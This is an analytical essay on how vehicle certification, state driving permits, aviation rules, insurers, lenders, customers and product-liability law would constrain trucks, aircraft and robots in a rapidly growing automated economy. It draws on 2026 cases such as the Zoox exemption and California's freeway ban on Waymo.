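An economy that doubles every year or two must also double the ore, steel and machinery it moves. Trucks carry more than 30 million tons of goods across the United States every day (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). A US truck maker can sell a new design after certifying for itself that the design meets federal safety standards. A self-driving truck may also need a state's permission to use public roads, and the state can later withdraw that permission. New aircraft types need prior approval, which is slow, but aircraft carry less than 1% of world trade by weight, and existing types can carry that freight.

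### How a truck maker certifies its own truck

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, most of which set measurable tests. Under the air-brake standard, for example, a typical loaded tractor unit must stop from 60 miles per hour within 250 feet. The maker decides which tests and calculations it needs to show compliance, attaches a label to each truck and starts selling, without NHTSA approving the design. NHTSA buys some vehicles and tests them, investigates complaints, and can order the maker to recall and repair a faulty model. But a diesel truck's engine needs an EPA emissions certificate, as most diesel generators do.

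The standards cover brakes, lights and mirrors, but not the software that drives. A self-driving truck with an ordinary cab and steering wheel can therefore go on sale without any federal test of how well its software drives. Safety groups objected to this gap, according to FreightWaves' *Safety groups oppose roadside warning exemption for driverless trucks*. NHTSA has started a three-year, $5 million project to develop the first performance standards for automated driving, as it announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

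The European Union requires type approval. The maker applies to a national authority, a technical service tests sample vehicles, and the authority approves the design and checks that the factory can reproduce it. One approval is valid throughout the EU. Driverless systems need separate approval, and the EU's 2022 rules for them originally covered only small production runs, generally up to 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. Germany also requires a state authority to approve the area where a driverless vehicle will run. Trials can still take place under these rules. *Lidl and Einride put Germany's first cab-less electric truck on public roads* (Salisbury, 2026) describes a driverless truck that delivers goods to a supermarket.

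### Trucks without a cab

Removing the cab saves weight and money, but several American standards assume that somebody is sitting in it.

| Standard | What it assumes | NHTSA's plans in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 101, controls and displays | A driver who can reach and read them | Update planned |
| 102, transmission | A driver who selects gears | Change proposed |
| 103 and 104, windscreen | Glass to defrost and wipe | Change proposed |
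| 111, mirrors | A driver who looks behind | Update planned |
| 121 and 136, heavy-truck brakes and stability control | Warning lights in the driver's view | Not on the published list |

NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) already dealt with vehicles that carry no people, which don't need airbags or seat belts. The latest changes help heavy trucks less than headlines such as Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions* suggest. The best-known proposal, covered in Trucks, Parts, Service's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, would change standard 135, which applies only to vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes. NHTSA's *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* studied how to adapt the heavy-truck brake standards, so some of the groundwork exists.

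Until the standards change, a maker can apply for an exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle rules. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* sets out the procedure. The maker usually has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments, and grants or denies the exemption. An exemption granted on this safety basis covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, after which the maker must apply again. Small manufacturers can instead apply on the basis of economic hardship, for an exemption that lasts three years.

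Few driverless vehicles have been through this process.

| Vehicle | Applied | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro's R2X delivery vehicle | October 2018 | Granted February 2020 | 16 |
| General Motors' Origin robotaxi | February 2022 | Withdrawn October 2024 | 32, with no decision |
| Zoox's robotaxi | August 2025 | Granted July 2026 | 11 |

The R2X had no seats or driving controls, and NHTSA exempted it from rules on mirrors, windscreens and backup cameras. Zoox, owned by Amazon, asked for exemptions from parts of eight standards. It applied on 22 August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026). Zoox's exemption was the first granted under Part 555 for a passenger vehicle without manual controls, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

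In June 2025 NHTSA promised faster exemption decisions, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted the criticism that they had taken years. Sidley's *Department of Transportation Announces a Streamlined Regulatory Exemption Process for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that the agency did not change the regulation and must still take public comments. The main change is that NHTSA now expects to settle many operating conditions separately. A maker can deploy its vehicles under an initial authorisation and later ask to add places or capabilities without reopening the whole application. An interim rule from 2026 also lets NHTSA extend an exemption to vehicles built before it was granted, so a maker can start production while it waits.

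A one-off delay of eleven months is tolerable, but the cap on vehicle numbers would hurt a fast-growing industry. US firms buy roughly 250,000 heavy trucks a year, 100 times what one exemption allows. A maker that built 500 cab-less trucks in its first year and grew at a rate of 0.8 a year would reach the cap two years later. NHTSA can't raise the cap because Congress set it in law. Bills over the past decade have proposed raising it to tens of thousands.

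Firms can avoid the cap by keeping the driver's cab. Glucker's *The Future Of Trucking Might Not Even Have A Driver's Cab* reports Humble Robotics' claim that its cab-less electric truck is 20% lighter than a conventional one. If an ordinary tractor and trailer weigh 15 tonnes empty, removing the cab would save 3 tonnes, so a truck at the US limit of about 36 tonnes could carry 24 tonnes instead of 21. The same freight would then need an eighth fewer trucks. If trucks made up 5% of all capital, removing the cab would raise growth only from 0.8 to about 0.805 a year.

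### Permission to drive

Even if a truck meets every vehicle standard, states decide whether it may drive itself on their roads, and their rules differ widely. Texas let driverless trucks operate for years with almost no special conditions, and in 2026 began to require an authorisation based largely on the operator's own statements. California's draft rules for heavy trucks are much stricter. A company would need one permit to test with a safety driver, a second to test without one and a third to deploy, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The draft called for 500,000 test miles before a company could move to the next permit. Twenty trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would cover that distance in three months, and a larger fleet would take less time.

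Several other states were still writing rules in August 2026, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports public wariness and lawsuits.

Federal rules for trucking companies cause different problems because they were written for human drivers. When a truck breaks down, the driver must put out warning devices within ten minutes, including one about 40 paces ahead of the truck and another 40 paces behind, which a driverless truck can't do. In 2023 the developer Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused in December 2024, according to Land Line. In October 2026, about three years after Aurora's request, the agency gave Aurora and its rival Kodiak a five-year exemption, as BriefTea's *US Clears Cab Beacons for Self-Driving Trucks* reports.

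FMCSA already interprets its rules as not requiring a human driver. A bill in Congress would make that interpretation law and exempt driverless trucks from working-hour limits and drug tests, according to FreightWaves' *DOT moves to clear the road for self-driving trucks*. FMCSA is also drafting its own rule on inspection, repair and operation. The Transportation Department's national strategy of September 2026 lists these plans but changes no regulation, according to Lockridge's *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026).

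Only Congress can fully replace the patchwork of state laws. Duffy asked for a voluntary national pilot programme that would override state laws, and for higher limits on exemptions, according to Holland & Knight (2026). These measures were likely to go into the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill introduced in May and summarised by NACo (2026), an association of US counties. Negotiations were still going on in mid-September, according to Wilson's *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (2026).

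### How many driverless trucks are on the road

Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, mostly on long routes in Texas and on to Arizona. The company plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), and the trucking firm Hirschbach intends to add 500 in 2027 and 2028. The engineering company Roush aims to be fitting Aurora's system to 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, as FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports. Kodiak still carries an observer between Dallas and Houston but plans to remove that person by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

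These fleets are tiny compared with the roughly 3 million heavy tractor units on US roads. They also haven't driven far enough to show how safe they are. Large US trucks cover about 60 million miles for each truck involved in a fatal crash, more than 100 times Aurora's total. A thousand trucks running day and night could cover that distance in about four months, so good evidence could be available soon after large-scale production starts.

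Even if regulators were slow to permit driverless trucks, this would not stop the first few doublings of the economy, because people can drive. The United States has about 2 million heavy-truck drivers in a workforce of more than 160 million. If automation elsewhere freed many workers and a tenth of the workforce drove trucks, road freight could grow eightfold before it ran short of drivers. Firms would have to pay and train the drivers, and trucks would stand idle while they slept, but by then states would have had years to approve automated driving.

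### California takes Waymo off the freeways

Regulators can also withdraw permission to drive after deployment. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV had already required corrective steps but decided they had not worked. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

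The order changed Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), so the company could not reclassify its freeway trips as tests. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets. The pause was the company's second on freeways that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

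Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The DMV still issued its order because of one recurring fault, which every car with the same software might share. A similar order would hurt a trucking company more, because long-distance freight depends on freeways, while robotaxis can still earn money in the city.

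Another reason to keep the cab for now is that a state could suspend a company's permission to run trucks without drivers. The company could then put human drivers in its ordinary trucks and carry on at a higher cost, but its cab-less trucks would have to stay parked.

### Mines, ports and private roads

Federal vehicle standards apply only to vehicles built mainly for public roads. A truck that stays inside a mine, port or factory estate therefore needs neither a Part 555 exemption nor a state's permission to drive itself. Mine and workplace safety rules still apply, and in the EU the truck comes under the same machinery rules as a robot.

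Driverless haulage is much more advanced in these places. Caterpillar and Komatsu, the two largest suppliers, each had about 700 driverless mine trucks in service by 2025. That year the Chinese power company Huaneng began using 100 driverless electric trucks, each able to carry 90 tonnes, at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Singapore's Tuas port moves containers with about 200 driverless vehicles.

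Mines are easier than highways because the owner controls the traffic, maps the roads and can keep people out, so the trucks' record there is weak evidence of how they would handle a police traffic stop. But an owner who builds a new industrial complex can create the same conditions. Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil wells in West Texas, ordered 100 of Kodiak's trucks for private roads between its sites and the wells. A growing robot economy could put a steelworks, a machine factory and a solar farm on one estate and connect them with its own roads. Public rules would apply wherever its trucks joined or crossed a public road.

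### Rail and ships

Railways and ships carry most heavy freight over long distances. American freight wagons don't need type approval from a federal agency, but the Association of American Railroads sets the standards that a wagon must meet before other railways will accept it. In the EU, an authority must approve each new type of rail vehicle. Neither system prevents a firm from building more copies of a design already in use. A firm can also run trains without drivers on a private railway, as the mining company Rio Tinto has done with ore trains in Western Australia since 2018.

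Ships need more outside approval. Classification societies, such as DNV and Lloyd's Register, are private organisations that review a ship's drawings, inspect it during construction and examine it regularly afterwards. Governments authorise them to carry out many legal inspections, and insurers rarely cover a ship without a society's certificate. Every ship goes through this process, but the inspectors do most of their work while the ship is being built. The societies can also hire more inspectors as orders grow.

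Crewless ships will take longer. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been planning a mandatory code for autonomous ships that would start in 2032. The delay matters little, because a crew of about 20 can sail a ship carrying 20,000 containers.

### What has to fly

The International Air Transport Association estimates that airlines carry less than 1% of world trade by weight but about a third by value. Chips, precision parts and urgent spares often go by air because they are light for their price and a late delivery can stop a production line.

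Rapid growth would make flying worthwhile for more goods. Suppose that sending something by air saves 30 days and costs $5 more per kilogram than sending it by sea. At a 5% cost of capital, a 30-day wait costs 0.4% of a product's value, so only goods worth more than about $1,200 a kilogram should fly. In an economy that grows at 0.8 a year, the same wait costs

e^(0.8 × 30/365) − 1 ≈ 6.8%

of the value, and the threshold falls to about $75 a kilogram.

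| Product | Rough value per kilogram | Worth flying today | Worth flying at growth of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server | $2,300 | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoid robot | $450 | No | Yes |
| Machine tool | $20 | No | No |
| Solar module | $3 | No | No |

A shortage of aircraft would therefore raise costs without stopping production. A firm that had to send robots by sea would lose about 7% of their value to the delay, minus what it saved on freight. It could avoid the trip by building the robots closer to its customers.

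### Whether existing aircraft types are enough

AI hardware is a good test because it is the most valuable cargo in the growth loop. A 12-kilowatt server like those Binder assumes weighs about 130 kilograms. One gigawatt of these servers would weigh roughly 11,000 tonnes and take 110 loads on a Boeing 777 freighter, which carries about 100 tonnes. If the world's lithography tools made only AI chips and their output reached the 200 gigawatts a year that Patel's figures imply, the servers would need about 22,000 flights a year, which 140 freighters could make at three round trips a week each. Airlines already operate more than 2,000 freighters, and passenger aircraft carry about half of all air cargo in their holds.

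Lithography tools themselves also travel by air. Even if each of 100 tools a year filled seven aircraft, they would need only 700 flights.

When demand outgrows the present freighters, firms can convert passenger aircraft. The conversion needs FAA approval, which can also be slow. Israel Aerospace Industries launched its 777 conversion in 2019 and received approval in 2025. But the approval covers later conversions to the same design, and the world has well over 20,000 passenger jets.

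Manufacturers can also keep building certified types, but regulators sometimes limit how many. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production of the type at 38 a month until October 2025. An international emissions standard also bars production of the current 777 freighter after 2027, and in December 2025 Boeing asked the FAA for an exemption to build 35 more. The freighters that Boeing and Airbus plan as replacements must be certified first. These limits could make air freight scarce and expensive in a fast-growing economy, but ships, converted passenger aircraft and local factories would keep the loop going.

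New aircraft types would matter more if governments restricted conventional jet fuel, since electric or hydrogen aircraft would need new designs. New types would also help factories and mines in places without roads or runways, though helicopters can already reach such sites at a high cost per tonne.

Small cargo drones may avoid the slow process of type certification. In the United States, a drone under 55 pounds can fly commercially without a type certificate, though it usually needs special permission to fly beyond the operator's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for drones of up to 1,320 pounds. The maker would declare that the design meets industry standards, and the agency would accept or reject the declaration. In 2024 China's aviation regulator certified a larger machine, AutoFlight's electric cargo aircraft, which takes off vertically and carries about 400 kilograms. A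 100-tonne freighter designed to fly without pilots would need a full type certificate in either country, but cargo firms could wait for it because two pilots add little to the cost of each tonne.

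## Insurers, lenders, courts and customers as substitutes for certification

Most hardware in the growth loop can lawfully go into service without a public authority's approval. But a firm's insurers, lenders and customers often demand tests that no law requires. Makers also have a reason to test because a court may order them to pay damages if their product injures someone. A firm that uses its own money to build robots for its own factories can avoid most of these checks.

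### Property insurers

Mill owners founded the American insurer FM almost two centuries ago to prevent losses as well as pay for them. It now insures one in four Fortune 500 companies and has nearly 2,000 engineers, according to FM's *Our organization*. The engineers make tens of thousands of site visits a year, and after each visit the client receives a risk score and a ranked list of recommendations, as FM's *A holistic approach to Risk Management* explains. FM also tests and approves products. FM Global's *DC Battery Systems* (2021), a guide to standby batteries, recommends approved equipment wherever it is available.

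If a client ignores this advice, the insurer can raise the premium, make the client bear more of each loss, exclude the hazard or refuse cover. Refusal amounts to a veto when a loan agreement requires insurance. Firms that can pay for their own losses may not need insurance, so *Property Loss Prevention* (Ditch, 2022), a talk by an FM engineer, goes too far in saying, "If it can't be insured, it won't exist."

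Insurance pricing can be a weaker incentive than it looks. According to Claims Journal's *FM Planning Its Largest Membership Credit of $1.5 Billion on Loss Prevention* (2026), FM is giving its members $1.5 billion in premium credits, which it attributes largely to their loss prevention. But each member's credit depends on how long that member has belonged, so the credit itself gives a single factory little reason to install better sprinklers.

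FM's tests have changed at least one product. Delta Electronics' backup battery for data centres had already shown compliance with the UL 9540A fire test. *UPS Battery Safety* (Zeng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how FM then overheated half the cells in one module and lit the gas they gave off. The fire spread to other modules, and part of the test room's ceiling collapsed. The sprinklers came on, but the cabinet kept much of the water out. Modules in the next cabinet rose above 260°C, hot enough for their cells to start releasing gas.

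Delta and FM redesigned the battery so that less heat passed between modules and more water reached them. In the second test, only the first module burned and its neighbours stayed below 100°C. The data-centre operator Equinix took part in the project and intended to use the battery, so a customer's wishes may have mattered as much as the insurer's.

Insurers worry that a fire in an unattended factory will go unnoticed. The insurer CNA's checklist, *Bright Ideas for Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2025), advises manufacturers to avoid flammable coolants and install automatic fire suppression. It also advises them to run only jobs that have proved reliable on fully staffed shifts, which would be hard for a factory that has no such shifts. FM's battery guide calls for alarms that report to a constantly attended place, which could be a distant control room. Ditch points out that robotic warehouses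 pack goods too densely for firefighters to enter, so the sprinklers may have to put out a fire by themselves.

### Lenders and "bankable" equipment

A bank that finances a solar farm usually depends on the farm's income for repayment, so it wants modules that will last for decades. Financiers call a module bankable if they are willing to lend to projects that use it. According to the test laboratory PVEL, an independent engineer often reviews the maker's finances, design, factory and test results for the lender. The engineering firm DNV did such a review for Elin's new module and factory. Lenders' engineers review inverters in a similar way, with more attention to failures in the field and the supply of spare parts.

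These reviews often include tests that go well beyond those required for a US listing. Kiwa PVEL's *The 2026 PV Module Reliability Scorecard* (2026) describes 600 temperature cycles instead of 200, and 2,000 hours of damp heat instead of 1,000. The longer damp-heat test takes 83 days, which would lengthen the shortest realistic test schedule from about 50 days to about 90.

In the latest results, 61% of module versions failed at least one test, and 87% of manufacturers had at least one failure. A listed module may therefore be less durable than a lender wants. The laboratory sells these tests and makes them deliberately harsh, so the results don't show that most modules would fail on a roof.

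A maker can still sell a solar module that has failed a test. Holz, a Deutsche Bank vice-president, wrote in *The myth of PV module manufacturers' bankability in project financing* (2012) that lenders occasionally refuse a technology or a supplier, but that there is no fixed process for becoming bankable. A maker that one bank turns down can look for another bank or for a buyer who pays in cash.

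### Customers and functional safety

Industrial customers often begin with a first-article inspection, which checks the first part from a new production process against every requirement on the drawing. Carmakers commonly also ask for measurements from a trial run of about 300 parts. Customers may also audit the supplier's factory to see how it calibrates instruments, traces materials and handles defects. These checks protect the buyer's own production, as a chipmaker's qualification of a new tool does. Robots could do most of the measuring in hours.

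Functional-safety certificates take longer. They cover whether a safety system, such as one that stops a robot when a gate opens, will work when needed. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. ISO 13849, which covers machine controls, has five performance levels, from a to e. Both standards set limits on dangerous failures, which leave the safety system unable to work.

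Level d, a common choice for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If 10,000 robots ran all year with safety systems at that limit, the number of dangerous failures would be

10,000 × 8,760 hours × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 88 a year

At level e there would be at most nine failures. A failure hurts someone only if a person gets in the way before anyone finds the fault. But the number of failures grows with the fleet, so a level that is adequate for a hundred robots near people may not be for a million.

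Neither standard requires a certificate from an outside laboratory, though customers often ask for one. The laboratory checks the failure calculations, the software and how it was developed, and how the system responds to deliberate faults. This can take a year or more for a new safety controller, but a robot maker can buy one that is already certified. These methods work poorly for a learned vision system, because engineers can't trace its decisions line by line.

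### What an injured person must prove

Suppose a robot throws a metal part across a factory and injures a visitor. In the United States, the visitor could sue the robot's maker for negligence, but would have to prove that the maker's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. Under strict product liability, the visitor need only prove that the robot was defective when the maker sold it and that the defect caused the injury. If the alleged defect is in the design, many states also expect the visitor to show that a safer design was practicable. A leading strict liability case, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), began when a home workshop machine, in use as a lathe, threw a piece of wood at its owner's head.

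A manufacturer can cite its compliance with safety standards as evidence that its design was reasonable, but US courts rarely treat compliance as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. The maker of a humanoid robot could similarly lose a case even if it had followed every published standard.

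The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or first used after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product. A maker is liable for defects caused by software updates it controls, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several situations. A court will presume a defect if:

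- the maker does not disclose relevant evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A thrown part would probably count as an obvious malfunction. If a neural network failed to recognise someone, the visitor might instead rely on the provision for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In those cases, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

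Chambers explains that in 2015 the EU's highest court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. That reasoning could apply to thousands of robots with the same software.

A CE mark and compliance with a harmonised standard would not automatically protect the maker from liability. The directive exempts the maker when a defect results from obeying a legal requirement, but harmonised standards are voluntary. Good test records could still help the maker rebut a presumption. The maker can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence.

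Lawsuits are slow compared with an industrial explosion. If a case took three years and the fleet grew at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, there would be 11 times as many robots at the judgment as at the start of the case. A maker that expects to lose may fix the fault before the judgment.

### Whether insurers make hardware safer

Steam boilers are the classic case of insurers acting as regulators. Boiler explosions killed many people in the nineteenth century, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. It could refuse to insure a boiler its inspectors thought dangerous. But explosions continued. One at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and the state introduced boiler rules two years later. Insurers' inspectors still carry out many of the inspections that US states require, so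 public rules extended the private system instead of replacing it.

FM reports large benefits from its own advice. After Hurricane Katrina, it found that sites following its recommendations had suffered one-eighth as much damage as others, according to BestWeek. FM's *Manufacturing* reports that average losses, relative to value, are more than ten times greater at sites without sprinklers than at sites with them. Both comparisons probably overstate the effect of the advice, since owners who follow it are likely to be more careful in other ways.

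Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers can achieve. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff identify seven ways insurers regulate their clients, including pricing, choosing whom to insure and writing conditions into contracts. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can outperform governments in some areas because they are better at gathering information. Critics reply that insurance makes people less careful, and that most of what insurers do only offsets this harm. FM's test of the Delta battery is a counterexample to the critics' view, because it exposed a weakness that the ordinary test had missed, but few insurers have a fire laboratory.

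An insurer can exclude a new risk instead of testing it. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injuries and property damage from a firm's general liability policy, and another removes that cover for the products the firm has sold. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, with no standard state-regulated product to replace the cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

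Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad AI exclusions could also cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Whether an exclusion would apply to a factory robot depends on how the policy defines generative AI. An exclusion may discourage a cautious buyer, but it does little to make robots safer because it sets no test for a maker to pass.

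### Designs with no loss history

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but a new design has none. In ESS News' *Why BESS insurers are sweating transformers and contractor errors over battery fires* (2026), underwriter Michael Carrington of Tokio Marine GX says the largest battery containers grew from 3 megawatt-hours in 2019 to 14.5. Insurers could not build loss records that quickly, so they rely heavily on large-scale fire tests. The best applications for cover also include a hazard analysis, an emergency plan and an independent engineer's report, according to Energy-Storage.news.

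Fire tests miss much of the risk. Most of the losses Carrington has seen came from contractors' mistakes or from other equipment, such as transformers. Some installers damaged the seals that keep water out of the containers, and others set off the fire-suppression system by accident.

Insurers can cover a new technology on stricter terms while they wait for evidence. In ESS News' *What insurers want battery developers to understand right now*, Carrington's colleague Oliver Litterick says their company has done this for early sodium-ion batteries. He wants at least five years of data on systems meant to stop a battery fire from spreading. An economy growing continuously at 0.8 a year would expand 55-fold in that time.

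Most machines in a fast-growing fleet are new. A fleet that has always grown at 0.8 a year has accumulated only 1/0.8, or 1.25, years of service for each machine now in use. Suppose 10,000 robots have had no serious fires in their 12,500 robot-years of work. An insurer can then be 95% confident that the rate of serious fires is below about one in 4,200 robot-years. This is useful evidence about faults that occur at random, but it reveals little about worn batteries or cracked insulation, because fewer than 200 of the robots would be over five years old.

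Insurers, like test laboratories, can hire more staff as demand grows. FM has more than twice as many engineers as federal OSHA had inspectors in June 2025, although it serves far fewer workplaces. FM's premium income rises with the value it insures. But if the economy doubled every 14 months, FM would need about 22,000 engineers after four years to keep pace, unless AI did much of their work.

Private laboratories can also change their tests without waiting for a standards committee. Kiwa PVEL (2026) revised its module tests in April after reports of glass breaking spontaneously in the field. But private checks protect the interests of whoever pays for them. FM states in its battery report that it "does not address life, safety, or health issues", so its approval is no substitute for a rule that protects neighbours.

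### A company that builds robots for itself

Suppose a company builds 20,000 robots for its own factories, pays for them from its profits and bears its own losses.

| Check | If the company sells the robots | If it keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Property insurer | The buyer's insurer may demand tests | None |
| Lender | The buyer's bank may demand a review | None |
| Customer | Inspections, audits and certificates | Only its own tests |
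| US product liability | Injured people can sue it as the maker | Strict liability rarely applies |
| EU product liability | Applies | Still applies to injuries |
| Workplace law and site permits | Mostly the buyer's duty | Its own duty |

In the United States, strict product liability generally applies to firms that sell or supply products to others, so it generally would not cover a company that makes robots only for its own use. Workers' compensation also bars most lawsuits against that company by its own employees, who could have sued an outside robot maker. A contractor's employee or a neighbour could still sue the company for negligence.

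The EU directive treats a firm that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so an injured visitor could still claim. But only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover damage to property used solely for business. If a robot burned down the factory next door, that factory's owner would have to rely on other national laws.

The company would still want robots that work, but fast growth would weaken its reasons to wait for safety tests. Suppose it owns 50 factories worth $200 million each, and each has a one-in-200 chance of burning down in any year. The expected loss is $50 million a year, or 0.5% of its capital, which would reduce its growth rate from 0.8 to 0.795 a year. If every finished machine had to wait three months for a test, the rate would fall to about 0.68. The company would therefore grow faster by skipping the tests, even if accidents destroyed up to about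 12% of its capital each year.

Testing each new design once would cost much less. The company would have good reason to do it, because a fault in shared software could stop all 50 factories at once, and self-insurance works badly when losses happen at the same time.

Few companies could avoid outside checks completely. The first factories may need loans, although profits could pay for later ones if robots recovered their cost in six weeks, as Binder calculates. A company would probably also buy chips, circuit breakers and steel from suppliers whose other customers demand tests. US states generally require employers to insure their workers, but most let large firms self-insure, and a company without employees would have nobody to insure.

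Liability also deters less when an accident could cost more than the company is worth. A company with $10 billion in assets cannot pay for $50 billion of damage, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no financial reason to prevent the last $40 billion. Governments could require insurance, as the United States does for trucking companies. An outside insurer would then have a reason to inspect the robots, but it would also need enough capital to pay for the accident.
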